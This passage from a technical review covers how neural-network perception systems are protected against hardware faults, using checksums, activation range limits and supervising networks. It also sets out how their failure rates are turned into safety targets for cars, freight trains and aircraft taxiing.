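Errors are harder to repair than to detect. According to *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026), some existing schemes cannot locate errors and others assume there is only one. The beam tests described earlier produced blocks of wrong values, so this assumption does not always hold.

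A row check adds less than 0.1% to the arithmetic for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. The measured overhead is higher, partly because the chip has to read more data. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) cites an average overhead of 8.89% for a version built into a GPU's multiplication routine. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) notes that the extra memory traffic is a particular problem for language models, whose speed already depends largely on memory.

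The two sums must agree exactly with integers, but rounding makes them differ slightly with floating-point numbers, so the check needs a tolerance. The usual tolerance formula multiplies the number of terms in each sum by the relative rounding error, and is valid only if the result is at most 0.01. For 4,096 terms, the result is about 0.0005 in 32-bit floating point but 32 in bfloat16.

Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, therefore measured the rounding differences in 20,000 fault-free bfloat16 products and extrapolated a tolerance that should give one false alarm per million products. Single bit flips in the results then gave the following outcome:

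| Flipped bit | Flips tested | Flips detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponent | 400 | 304 (76%) |
| Sign | 200 | 155 (78%) |

The check caught none of 600 samples with flips in the lowest fraction bits. Khosla had set a target of 90% for exponent bits before collecting any data.

The alarm missed these errors because they were below its threshold. According to the published figures, that threshold was about 13 in this test, while a typical entry of the product was about 21. Flipping the sign of an entry changes it by twice its magnitude, so entries with a magnitude below about 6.5 could change sign without triggering the alarm. The test used random matrices on one type of GPU, and a real network would have a different threshold.

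Faulty hardware may produce errors that are smaller still. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied computers that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service and found that the errors were relatively small in most cases. Khosla reports that checksums missed the corruption on 14 of the 15 faulty machines in that study, even in 32-bit floating point. Many small errors would not change a detector's output, so checksums could catch a larger share of the harmful errors than this figure suggests. During training, however, the small errors led to different final weights and sometimes to sudden jumps in the loss.

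### Range limits on activations

Range limits rely on the fact that most harmful bit flips produce huge numbers. The protected network compares each activation with the range that its layer normally produces and replaces any value outside it. Chen and colleagues call their version Ranger. It takes the bounds from fault-free data:

1. Run the network on a sample of training images and record the smallest and largest activation in each layer.
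2. Use these extremes as the bounds. Tighter bounds would remove more errors but also alter more correct values.
3. Check the values after each activation function, and again after any pooling or rearranging step that follows it.

The additional check after pooling stops errors from spreading. In an example from Chen and colleagues, one layer has an upper bound of 10 and the next a bound of 1,000. A fault during pooling turns a 2 into 1,026, and the next layer copies this value into all its outputs. If the network checks only after that layer, every output becomes 1,000. A check directly after pooling reduces the value to 10 before it spreads.

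Chen and colleagues used 20% of the training images to set the limits. For VGG16, this took about 186,000 images and roughly an hour of computing. When they ran VGG16 on new images without faults, values exceeded the limits in only 5 of 50,000 cases, and the limits did not reduce the accuracy of any of their eight networks. The limits increased the amount of arithmetic by 0.53% on average, and the measured running time rose from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds.

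Ranger reduced the share of faults that changed the answer from 14.92% to 0.44% across six image classifiers, a coverage of 97%. It worked slightly better for one steering network, where the share fell from 24.98% to 0.49%, but for another, Nvidia's Dave, the share fell only from 20.42% to 7.35%. Dave calculates its steering angle with a function that turns small input errors into large output errors.

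These results depend on the fault model. Chen and colleagues used fixed-point numbers, injected faults into the results of operations and assumed that error correction protects the memory. They tested only ten inputs per network and excluded the last layer. Range limits don't help there because the layer's values directly determine the answer, so Chen and colleagues suggest duplicating the layer instead.

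#### Clipping or zeroing

Ranger clips an excessive value to the nearest bound. The alternative is to set it to zero. If a layer's activations normally lie between 0 and 45, a corrupted value of 10³⁸ becomes 45 with clipping and 0 with zeroing.

The choice between clipping and zeroing matters most for weight faults. A corrupted weight can make a whole output channel exceed the bound. Clipping then sets the entire channel to the bound, the largest value the layer can output, which affects the next layer as if a very strong feature were present across the whole image. Zeroing removes the channel, which a network with many channels can often tolerate. But if an unusual, fault-free image produces an activation of 46, clipping hardly changes it, while zeroing removes the strongest signal in the layer.

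Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, also tried a method called Backflip, which uses the size of the corrupted value to guess the original. A value more than 2⁶⁴ times the upper bound can only come from a flip of the top exponent bit, so the original was between 0 and 2. Backflip sets such values to 0. It sets values between twice the bound and 2⁶⁴ times the bound to 2, and clips smaller out-of-bound values to the bound.

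None of these methods detects a wrong value within the normal range, such as an activation that a fault changes from 12 to 40 or to 0. Infinity always falls outside the range, but NaN needs a separate test because comparing it with a range limit always returns false. Infinity and NaN together made up only about 1% of the wrong values in the GPU simulations by Tung and colleagues.

### A safety case based on range limits

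A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Geissler and colleagues built a prototype safety case, based on range limits, for three image classifiers. They set the limits using 143,000 training images and tested the networks on 1,000 images from 20 classes of ImageNet, a large public image set. They injected faults by flipping bits in 32-bit floating-point weights and activations (neuron outputs).

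To measure detection, they flipped one random bit per image in the unprotected networks and recorded whether any activation left its range.

| Network | Weight faults that changed the answer | Of these, with a value out of range | Neuron faults that changed the answer | Of these, with a value out of range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 1.8% | 99.7% | 1.3% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 2.4% | 99.7% | 1.6% | 100% |
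| AlexNet | 2.2% | 98.9% | 1.3% | 99.4% |

A separate test of correction flipped only sign and exponent bits, which makes the unprotected SDC rates about four times as high as in the table. With ten such flips, at least 50% of answers were wrong for weight faults and 32% for neuron faults. Zeroing and Backflip reduced these rates to about 1% or less and below 0.5%, respectively. Clipping was clearly weaker against weight faults, especially in VGG-16 and AlexNet.

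The argument has one main goal, that the system is sufficiently safe in the presence of soft errors, and three supporting goals:

- The system detects critical soft errors. The evidence is the close link between wrong answers and values out of range.
- The system mitigates soft errors. The evidence is the lower SDC rate with range limits.
- The system does not make errors more severe. The evidence comes from a separate test with traffic camera images.

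For the traffic test, Geissler and colleagues sorted 11 classes into vulnerable road users, other road users and background. They counted a mistake as critical if it moved an object to a less vulnerable group, such as from pedestrian to background. Without protection, up to 41% of wrong answers from weight faults and up to 78% of those from neuron faults were critical. The shares were similar or lower with protection. Under this measure, mistaking a car for a pedestrian is not critical, although that mistake could make a vehicle brake without reason.

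They combine the goals in a formula for risk:

risk = Σ P_failure × [(1 − P_detection) + (1 − P_mitigation)] × severity

The sum covers all types of fault. The expression in square brackets is a good approximation when the probabilities of detection and mitigation are both close to 1. It can't hold in general, because without any detection or mitigation it would count each failure twice. If a corruption is harmless only when the system both detects and mitigates it, the exact expression is 1 − P_detection × P_mitigation.

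Geissler and colleagues explicitly assume that the test images represent the conditions in which the system will operate, and that a suitable independent data set exists for setting the bounds. For a car, the images have to include conditions such as low sun, snow and tunnels. If they don't, correct activations might exceed the bounds, and the protection itself could cause mistakes. A manufacturer that extends the operating area would have to check the bounds again.

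The argument also requires a number format with eight exponent bits, so it does not apply directly to networks with 8-bit integers or half precision. It assumes that the system can repeat the calculation or switch to a backup after a detectable error, and that bit flips in weights and activations realistically represent soft errors. The last of these assumptions is the weakest, because many hardware faults corrupt whole blocks of values or disrupt control logic.

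### Fault-aware training and supervising networks

Fault-aware training injects faults while the network learns, so that the network relies less on any single value. The finished network needs no additional computation, but it gives no warning when a fault occurs. The method lengthens training and can reduce accuracy on fault-free hardware. It also produces a new network, so the manufacturer must repeat the validation.

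The protection is most credible against faults like those used in training, although it may extend to others. Liu and colleagues used one model of stuck weights in an automated search for fault-tolerant network designs, and the resulting network also outperformed standard ones under two other models of weight faults. For known permanent faults, engineers can bypass the defective arithmetic units and retrain the network to compensate, but each pattern of defects requires separate retraining.

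Another approach leaves the original network unchanged and adds a small one that checks its output. In *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026), the supervising network takes a classifier's scores for all classes and predicts whether a fault has made the answer wrong. When a fault causes a handwritten 5 to be classified as a 7, the scores for the other digits differ from those a real 7 typically produces.

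Cano-Páez and colleagues used simulated bit flips to train supervisors for five classifiers. The supervisors increased the number of parameters by only 0.3% to 1.1%. They missed 4.6% to 8.6% of wrong answers and raised false alarms for 2.6% to 12.0% of correct ones.

Half of the test examples were wrong answers caused by faults, but in a car, hardware faults would affect very few images. At ten images per second, false alarm rates of 2.6% and 12.0% would produce about 900 and 4,300 false alarms an hour. The rates may be lower for networks without faults, because half of the correct answers in the test came from networks with a harmless fault. Even so, almost every alarm would be false. Cano-Páez and colleagues suggest reloading the weights and repeating the calculation after an alarm, which is practical only if alarms are rare.

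The test also left out images that the classifier gets wrong on its own, so it is unclear how the supervisor would respond to them. It flipped bits in 16-bit fixed-point numbers, which cannot represent the enormous values that floating-point weights can take.

### How the level of injection changes the ranking

Range limits and similar methods usually get their coverage figures from faults injected into weights and activations. Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening*, examined whether these figures hold up closer to the hardware. They compared three methods:

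- Ranger, as described above
- Swap ReLU6, which uses an activation function that never exceeds 6
- Adaptive Clipper, which combines limits on activations with further training

At the software level, they flipped bits in weights and activations. At the instruction level, they used a modified NVBitFI to simulate permanent faults in a real GPU, with one bit stuck in a register or in an arithmetic unit's inputs or outputs. They then matched the number of software flips to how often the stuck bits had changed a value. The table shows the accuracy at the higher of the two error rates they compared.

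| Network and fault | No protection | Adaptive Clipper | Swap ReLU6 | Ranger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MobileNetV2, flips in weights | 66.6% | 72.5% | 81.6% | 69.4% |
| MobileNetV2, stuck bit in an arithmetic unit | 34.3% | 49.1% | 60.6% | 68.5% |
| ResNet18, flips in weights | 30.7% | 41.3% | 30.6% | 43.9% |
| ResNet18, stuck bit in an arithmetic unit | 67.3% | 50.4% | 71.7% | 42.5% |

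For ResNet18, Ranger was the best option against flipped weights but the worst against a faulty arithmetic unit, where accuracy was nearly 25 points lower than with no protection. This may be because a stuck bit can also corrupt the instructions that carry out the range check. The software-level tests produced no crashes or other detected errors, whereas these made up to 47.5% of outcomes for register faults in MobileNetV2.

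The details are less certain than the overall result. For MobileNetV2, the paper's discussion and conclusion contradict each other on which method does best when judged by wrong classifications. The reported fault-free accuracies for two of the protected versions also differ between the two levels, although the networks should be the same. The instruction-level faults affected only one thread on one of the GPU's multiprocessors. The type and location of the fault may explain part of the difference in results under faults, because one level used flipped bits in weights and the other used stuck bits in hardware.

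Even with these problems, the comparison shows that a coverage figure belongs to a particular set of faults and can't simply be applied to a whole chip. An engineer needs a separate coverage for each source of silent corruption, weighted by how much that source contributes:

total coverage = Σ (share of the unprotected SDC rate × coverage for that source)

Suppose a chip has 64 FIT of silent corruption. If a software-level coverage of 97% applies to all of it, 1.9 FIT remain. If only half of the corruption resembles the injected bit flips, and the measure prevents 20% of the rest, the total coverage is 58.5% and 26.6 FIT remain. Coverage is negative for a fault type that the measure makes worse, as Ranger did in ResNet18.

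Esposito and colleagues needed about 96 hours for the instruction-level tests and three for the software-level tests, which ran on a different computer. A team could therefore use software-level tests while developing a protective measure and run the slower instruction-level tests only on the version it intends to use.

### Faults in the protection itself

The hardware that runs protective measures can also fail. Ranger, for example, stores its bounds in memory. If the upper bound is 45 in 32-bit floating point, flipping its top exponent bit changes it to about 10⁻³⁷. The check then reduces every positive activation in that layer to almost zero, and the network loses the information it needs about the image. Flipping the next exponent bit instead raises the bound to about 8 × 10²⁰. The network still works normally, but the layer has lost most of its protection.

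The raised bound is a latent fault, as is a comparator that always reports agreement between two copies or a supervising network whose output is stuck at "no error". Cano-Páez and colleagues injected faults only into the classifier, so their detection rates are for a supervisor without faults.

Designers can store the bounds with error correction and run the checks on separate circuits. They can also test the protection regularly by feeding it a wrong value and confirming that it responds. If unnoticed failures of a check occur at a constant rate, testing it at every start reduces the average time without protection from half the vehicle's remaining life to half a journey. The test must cover the whole path from the check to the vehicle's reaction, because the check provides no protection if its alarm doesn't reach the brakes.

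## Error metrics and failure-rate targets for the model's own mistakes

A detector can miss a pedestrian on hardware that works perfectly, and no checksum or range limit will correct that error. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) points out that a vehicle can satisfy ISO 26262 completely and still cause accidents if its behaviour is wrong. A separate standard, ISO 21448, therefore covers the safety of the intended functionality, including functional insufficiencies. Developers who follow it identify conditions, such as bad weather or poor reflections, that can trigger hazardous behaviour.

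Nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like, so part of the evidence has to come from measured error rates. According to Hoss and colleagues, UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires at least the false-negative and false-positive rates as evidence of acceptable perception, but lets the manufacturer choose the tests.

### What a failure rate means for a network

A trained network on intact hardware makes the same mistake every time it receives the same image, so its failures are systematic, and standards don't normally set probabilities for systematic failures. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* that a probability still makes sense for a network, because faults are likely to remain after development and statistical tests can estimate how often the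 network's inputs will activate them.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, expresses the idea as a formula:

P(failure) = Σ P(x) × e(x)

The network's failure probability is the sum of P(x)e(x) over all possible inputs x, where P(x) is the probability that x is the next input, and e(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. The randomness comes entirely from P(x), so the same network has a different failure probability on a motorway than in a city centre.

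The unit also needs to be clear. IEC 61508 sets a failure rate per hour for a function that runs continuously, such as collision avoidance, and a failure probability per demand for one that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown. A car that encounters ten pedestrians an hour and completely misses only one in 10,000 still misses 10⁻³ pedestrians per hour, which is 100,000 times the upper limit of SIL 4.

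### Remaining error and accuracy rates

A wrong answer is less dangerous if it comes with a low confidence score, because the vehicle can then slow down or use another sensor. In a set of safety-argument templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe two classifier measures that take this into account. Both treat an answer as certain if its confidence reaches a chosen threshold.

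remaining error rate (RER) = certain but wrong answers / all inputs

remaining accuracy rate (RAR) = certain and right answers / all inputs

The following example shows a classifier that gets 950 of 1,000 inputs right.

| Threshold | Certain and right | Certain but wrong | Uncertain | RAR | RER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 950 | 50 | 0 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 900 | 10 | 90 | 90% | 1% |
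| 0.9 | 800 | 1 | 199 | 80% | 0.1% |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 removes nine confident errors, but the vehicle also treats 100 more correct answers as untrustworthy. A high enough threshold reduces the RER to zero, but the vehicle then never moves. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore suggest setting a maximum for the RER and a minimum for the RAR.

On a public dataset of German traffic signs, some methods reached an RAR above 80% with an RER below 0.1%, close to the values in the last row of the example. Bloomfield and colleagues consider these results promising but not yet safe enough. At 30 images per second, an RER of 0.1% means a confident error every 33 seconds on average.

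Both rates depend on how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Another classifier might also get 950 inputs right, with the same 800 certain and right answers, but give 30 of its 50 errors a score above 0.9. Its RER would then be 3% instead of 0.1%.

Confidence scores don't have to be accurate probabilities to separate right answers from wrong ones. In the traffic-sign comparison, one method trained the network to output its own confidence and another combined several networks. The first generally gave lower scores, but a threshold of 0.7 worked about as well for it as 0.9 did for the second. A safety requirement therefore can't set a fixed threshold, and developers have to find a new one whenever they retrain the network.

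The approach depends on the fallback being safe, which is doubtful if the fallback is to stop in a motorway tunnel. It also fits detectors less well than classifiers. If a detector misses a pedestrian, it produces no box and no confidence score, so there is no uncertain answer to trigger the fallback.

### Reliability weighted by the operational profile

An error rate measured on a test set applies in operation only if the test set contains each kind of input about as often as the vehicle encounters it. Engineers call the distribution of inputs in operation the operational profile. The next table uses assumed figures for one detector.

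| Condition | Error rate | Share of a balanced test set | Share of driving in a mild region | Share of driving in a snowy region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daylight | 0.1% | 33.3% | 90% | 70% |
| Night | 1% | 33.3% | 9% | 10% |
| Snow | 10% | 33.3% | 1% | 20% |
| Weighted error rate | | 3.7% | 0.28% | 2.17% |

The balanced test set overstates this detector's error rate in the mild region by a factor of 13. The mild region's error rate would be just as misleading for the snowy region, where the rate is nearly eight times as high.

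Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply the same weighting to much smaller groups of inputs. They estimate the probability that the network misclassifies the next random input in four steps:

1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.
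2. Estimate how often inputs from each cell occur in use, by smoothing the collected data into a continuous distribution.
3. Generate random inputs within each cell and record the share that the network gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its share of use, and add up the results.

The first test of the method used points in a square, which a network had to sort into two classes. One set of points came from a challenge by the rail company Siemens Mobility. If the two classes represent red and green traffic lights, labelling a red point green is the dangerous mistake.

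| Data set | Error rate on test data | Estimate weighted by profile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Synthetic points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Synthetic points, dense | 0.79% | 0.52% |

If the test points follow the operational profile, the two columns should roughly agree, but the estimate is up to ten times lower. A likely reason is that the method has no correct label for cells without collected data, so it uses the answer the network gives most often in that cell. A network that is wrong throughout such a cell gets a perfect score there. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they must assume the network does better than random guessing in every cell. The gap is largest for the sparse data, which fits this explanation.

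The published confidence bounds also seem too narrow. For the Siemens data, the upper bound is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. With the variance given in the same table, the paper's formula gives an upper bound of about 0.88%.

Images have too many pixels to divide into cells this way, so Dong and colleagues compress each image into a small number of features, estimate the operational profile from those, and test only a sample of regions. They assume that the collected data reflect real use, but acknowledge that this may be false because developers often balance their training data across classes.

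*Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception* (Schleiß, Hagiwara and colleagues, 2022) proposes dividing the operating conditions instead of the pixels. The method derives a performance target for each network in the perception system from the acceptable risk, then allocates tests to each condition according to its risk. This approach is easier to explain to an assessor, but an average for "rain at night" can still hide a kind of pedestrian that the network always misses.

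### How a target changes the test requirement

Kläs and colleagues show how to test a network against a target, using a stop-sign detector for public roads in Germany. The detector may miss a sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases, and the tests have to demonstrate this with 99.99% confidence. On 100,000 images of stop signs, it must miss fewer than 149. The limit is below 200, which is 0.2% of the images, because a detector that slightly exceeds the target rate could still miss fewer than 200 by chance.

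They then add complications one at a time. Each row in the table includes all the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Highest miss rate the tests may show |
| --- | --- |
| Ideal conditions and perfect labels | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of use is outside the tested conditions | 0.15% |
| A runtime check catches at least 30% of missed signs | 0.21% |
| The car detects 49.5% of use outside the tested conditions | 0.25% |
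| 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.15% |

These miss rates are upper confidence bounds, so the observed rates have to be lower. The car might leave the tested conditions by crossing into France, for example, and it can detect this from its GPS position. Nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the tested conditions, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the detector always fails there. They also assume that every wrong label hides a missed sign. In the ideal case from the first row, wrong labels alone would lower the limit from 149 missed signs to 64.

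Under these assumptions, use outside the tested conditions limits how low a miss probability anyone can demonstrate, however much testing they do. If such use makes up 0.05% of cases and the car can't detect when it happens, that limit is 0.05%, even for a detector that never fails in the tests. The 0.05% comes partly from expert judgement, so the final result is less objective than a confidence level of 99.99% makes it seem.

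### Does AI need a SIL?

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue that a deep learning system needs a safety integrity level (SIL) whenever a wrong output could hurt someone. The hazard analysis that sets the SIL treats the control system as a black box, so an automated braking function needs the same SIL whether it uses hand-written rules or a neural network.

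The harder question is how to show that a network meets its SIL. Since the network will sometimes be wrong on intact hardware, Braband and Schäbe propose giving it part of the allowance that normally covers random hardware failures. In their example, a SIL 1 function that acts on demand may fail in at most one of ten demands. They assign half of this to the hardware and half to a simple classifier:

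0.05 = α + 2γ

Here α is the probability that the classifier makes the dangerous mistake. The classifier estimates the mean and spread of each class from a sample, and γ allows for the chance that a true value lies outside its confidence bound. The chosen values are 0.025 for α and 0.0125 for γ.

The classifier sorts objects by a single measurement that follows a normal distribution, so an α of 0.025 puts the boundary about two standard deviations from the mean of the class in danger. The limit given for SIL 4 is one failure in 10,000 demands. Splitting that limit the same way would put the boundary about four standard deviations out, beyond which only one object in 40,000 lies. A developer would need a very large sample to check whether the distribution is still normal there, and images are far more complicated than a single measurement.

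This proposal conflicts with established practice, which gives software faults no share of the failure rate. IEC 61508 also advises against using artificial intelligence at SIL 2 and above. Braband and Schäbe reply that this advice concerns AI that corrects faults in a control system, not AI that performs the function itself. In aviation, Pai also departs from the convention on software faults by including poor network performance in a fault tree alongside hardware failures.

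In 2019 Putzer proposed an AI failure rate, λ_AI, similar to the hazard rate in functional safety. Braband and Schäbe object that he gives no concise definition of it. Without a definition of failure, one team could count every missed bounding box and another only missed pedestrians in the car's path, and their rates for the same network could differ by orders of magnitude.

A dangerous failure could be defined as it is in standards for protective sensors. A light curtain, for example, stops a machine when someone reaches through its beams, and it fails dangerously if it doesn't send the stop signal in time. A pedestrian detector would fail dangerously if it neither reported a person in a specified area within a specified time nor signalled a fault. Such failures can be counted, but someone still has to choose an area and a time that suit the vehicle's speed and braking distance.

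Braband and Schäbe, who don't claim to have solved the problem of evidence, see only two ways to avoid an extensive assessment of the AI. One is to use it where mistakes have no critical consequences. The other is to have a simpler conventional system with the required SIL check its decisions and block dangerous ones. The second option is difficult for a pedestrian detector, because the simpler system would have to detect a person itself to notice that the network had missed them.

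A dangerous function needs a safety target whatever technology it uses. But a target is useful only if someone can show that the network meets it, and for the stricter SILs this takes a very large amount of testing.

### From failures per hour to failures per frame

A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If every wrong frame were a hazard, a limit of 10⁻⁸ hazardous failures per hour would allow

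10⁻⁸ / 108,000 ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ wrong frames per frame

This limit is about one wrong frame in 11 trillion. Like the earlier estimate for SIL 1, it is too strict, because most wrong frames cause no hazard. If one wrong frame in a million led to a hazard, the limit would be about one wrong frame in 11 million. A per-frame target therefore depends almost entirely on how often wrong frames are assumed to lead to a hazard.

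Test drives avoid this assumption if the team counts hazardous failures per hour directly. If these occur independently at a constant rate, the 3/n rule for fault injections without any silent corruption also works for hours. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than λ, the team needs T failure-free hours, where

T ≈ 3 / λ

| Level | Upper limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
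| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ |

Braband and Schäbe cite the same figure for SIL 4 but 3 × 10⁶ hours for SIL 1, ten times what the formula gives. They add that even these hours are hard to accumulate. For SIL 4, a single vehicle would have to drive day and night for about 34,000 years, and a fleet of 1,000 vehicles for 34 years.

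One failure during the test would raise the required test time to about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours. A system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has only a 5% chance of completing 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its true rate would have to be about 1/28 of the limit.

### Why frames are not independent trials

Counting frames instead of hours can overstate how much evidence a test provides. A hundred hours of video contain 10.8 million frames, but a car waiting at a crossing may record the same pedestrian in 300 consecutive frames. If the network recognises her in the first, it will probably recognise her in most of the other 299, so those frames add little new evidence.

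Statisticians approximate this loss of information with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per encounter, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same encounter. For 10,000 frames from 100 encounters and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 198. If the test found no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 1.5%, compared with 0.03% if all 10,000 frames were independent.

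Different encounters can also be correlated. A thousand pedestrians recorded on one sunny afternoon provide little evidence of how the model performs on pedestrians in heavy rain. Dong and colleagues' method doesn't solve this problem, because its definition of failure probability also treats successive inputs as independent.

Even a long test with independent encounters applies only to the conditions it covered. If 1% of later driving happens in a new condition with a hazard rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, that condition alone adds 10⁻⁷ per hour to the average rate, which is ten times the SIL 4 limit. A test without this condition would not reveal the problem, even after 3 × 10⁸ hours. The new condition might be a type of vehicle that didn't exist during the test, or a camera behind a different windscreen.

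Retraining has a similar effect. The new network may fix a known weakness but introduce another, so failure-free hours from the old version can't simply count towards the new one. A manufacturer that updates its network every few months would need a very large fleet to reach 3 × 10⁸ hours with any single version.

### Obstacle detection for freight trains

Redundancy can lower the failure rate that each network has to achieve. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) applies it to freight trains that run with no driver or other staff on board. The target is a hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3.

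Each detection module has two channels with different cameras, processor boards and power supplies. One channel analyses the images with a neural network and the other with conventional image processing. If the channels disagree or one reports unusable images, the module signals a fault and the train can stop. A hazard occurs when there is an obstacle or the images are unusable, and the module reports neither condition. This definition is close to that of failure for protective sensors.

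The train has three such modules and continues normally only if all three agree that the track is clear. An obstacle therefore has to escape all six channels. With an assumed miss probability of 5% per channel and independent misses, the probability is

0.05⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ per obstacle

Peleska and colleagues model the channels and voters in more detail and conclude that the complete system can meet the SIL 3 target with cameras alone. They limit this claim to trains travelling at up to 120 km/h, because nobody has published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based obstacle detection at higher speeds. Requiring agreement makes false alarms more frequent, since one from any module can stop the train. If each module gives a false alarm in one of 1,000 checks, the train gets about three per 1,000 checks.

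One method estimates the neural network's miss probability by grouping images that the network processes in an equivalent way. The tests must include at least one image from every known group. The method also estimates the probability that the next image belongs to a group the tests haven't found, and counts any such image as a missed obstacle. This assumption is more cautious than that of Dong and colleagues, who use the network's own answer as the correct label for empty cells.

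The result depends heavily on the channels being independent. To test this, Peleska and colleagues identify the pixels that led each channel to its answer and check statistically whether the two sets are related. If the sets are related, the researchers retrain the network on different data or change its structure. However, two channels can use different pixels and still both miss a dark object at night, because the scene is hard for any camera. A test on ordinary images is also unlikely to reveal a rare situation in which all channels fail.

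If all six channels miss one obstacle in 10,000 for a shared reason, the joint miss probability in the example is at least 10⁻⁴, about 6,400 times the calculated value. Peleska and colleagues recognise fog, snow and sandstorms as common causes and expect at least one channel to detect when its images become shapeless or turn into noise. An obstacle that blends into the track in a clear image would not trigger this check. The three modules also need differently trained networks, because identical copies would make the same mistake on the same image.

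### Sign detection for aircraft braking

Pai derives a target for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "no entry" sign. The system is only a backup for pilots, who are supposed to see the sign themselves, so the safety assessment rates a failed warning as minor. Aviation rules allow minor failures at a rate of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour. The analysis assigns part of this rate to missed signs, assumes four-hour flights with two signs each, and arrives at a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation.

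The system has to confirm a sign from a sequence of 12 images. The sequence length follows from a taxiing speed of up to 30 knots, a pilot reaction time of three seconds, braking at up to 6 m/s² and a detection distance of 85 metres. Reacting and braking take about 66 metres, which leaves roughly 1.2 seconds to detect the sign.

Pai requires at least six detections in the 12 images, in any order. The system therefore misses the sign if the network fails in seven or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image and all images are independent, the probability of missing the sign is

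P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(12 − i), for i = 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. At p = 0.124, the result equals the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. With a network that misses the sign in one in ten images, the system then misses about one sign in 20,000 (5 × 10⁻⁵).

A miss rate of 10% per image is a realistic goal. In 2021, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote that even the best detectors rarely exceeded a precision and recall of 0.9 on single images under ideal conditions. The aircraft detector also has an easier task than most, because it has to detect only one type of sign.

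To check the miss rate, Pai allows a measurement error of 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124. With at most a 0.1% chance of a larger error, the required number of test images is

n ≥ ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393

This is a manageable number, but the images have to be independent and representative. If a team films each sign in 12 consecutive images and the results for the same sign are correlated, it would need far more than 2,200 signs.

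The result is also very sensitive to correlation between the 12 images in use, though Pai defends the assumption that they are independent. If 1% of signs were so dirty that the network missed them in 60% of images, and it missed the others in 9.5%, the average miss rate would still be 10% and the network would meet its requirement. But the system would miss about two thirds of the dirty signs, or 0.67% of all signs, which is 33 times the limit. If the 12 results for each sign were always identical, the system would miss 10% of signs.

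The derivation covers only situations where a sign is present, and it assumes that nothing else in view looks like one. It therefore sets no limit on false alerts, although Pai includes them in the fault tree. Requiring three detections instead of six would make missed signs much rarer, but it would also let fewer wrong detections trigger an alert.

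## When a perception error becomes a hazard

Pai's system can miss a taxiway sign in six of 12 images and still warn the pilots. The software that processes a car detector's output provides similar protection. Tracking links detections from one frame to the next, fusion combines data from the sensors, and planning chooses a path and a speed. Each stage removes some perception errors but not all.

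### From the detector to the brakes

| Stage | Errors it removes | Errors it passes on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracking | Short gaps in the detection of a known object; ghosts that last only a frame or two | Objects the detector never found; ghosts that persist |
| Fusion | Errors that another sensor contradicts | Errors that the sensors share, or that come from the sensor with the most influence |
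| Planning | Errors too far from the car's path to matter | Missed objects and ghosts on or near the path |
| Braking and steering | Late detections, while there is still room to respond | Detections that come too late; unnecessary braking for ghosts |

A tracker that waits for several detections before it accepts an object rejects brief ghosts, but it also reacts later to a real pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. Keeping a lost object for several frames bridges short gaps, but it also prolongs any ghost the tracker has accepted. Fusion involves a similar choice, because a car that accepts a detection from either the camera or the lidar misses fewer objects but brakes for more ghosts than one that requires both to agree.

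An undetected car in the vehicle's own lane affects the plan because the planner treats the lane as free, while one in a side street doesn't, at least until it pulls out.

### Fourteen misses in a row

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Weiss and Trapp (2025) consider a stopped car ahead of an automated vehicle. The tracker loses the car after nine consecutive missed detections, and they calculate that five more lead to a crash. At ten frames per second, the whole sequence takes 1.4 seconds.

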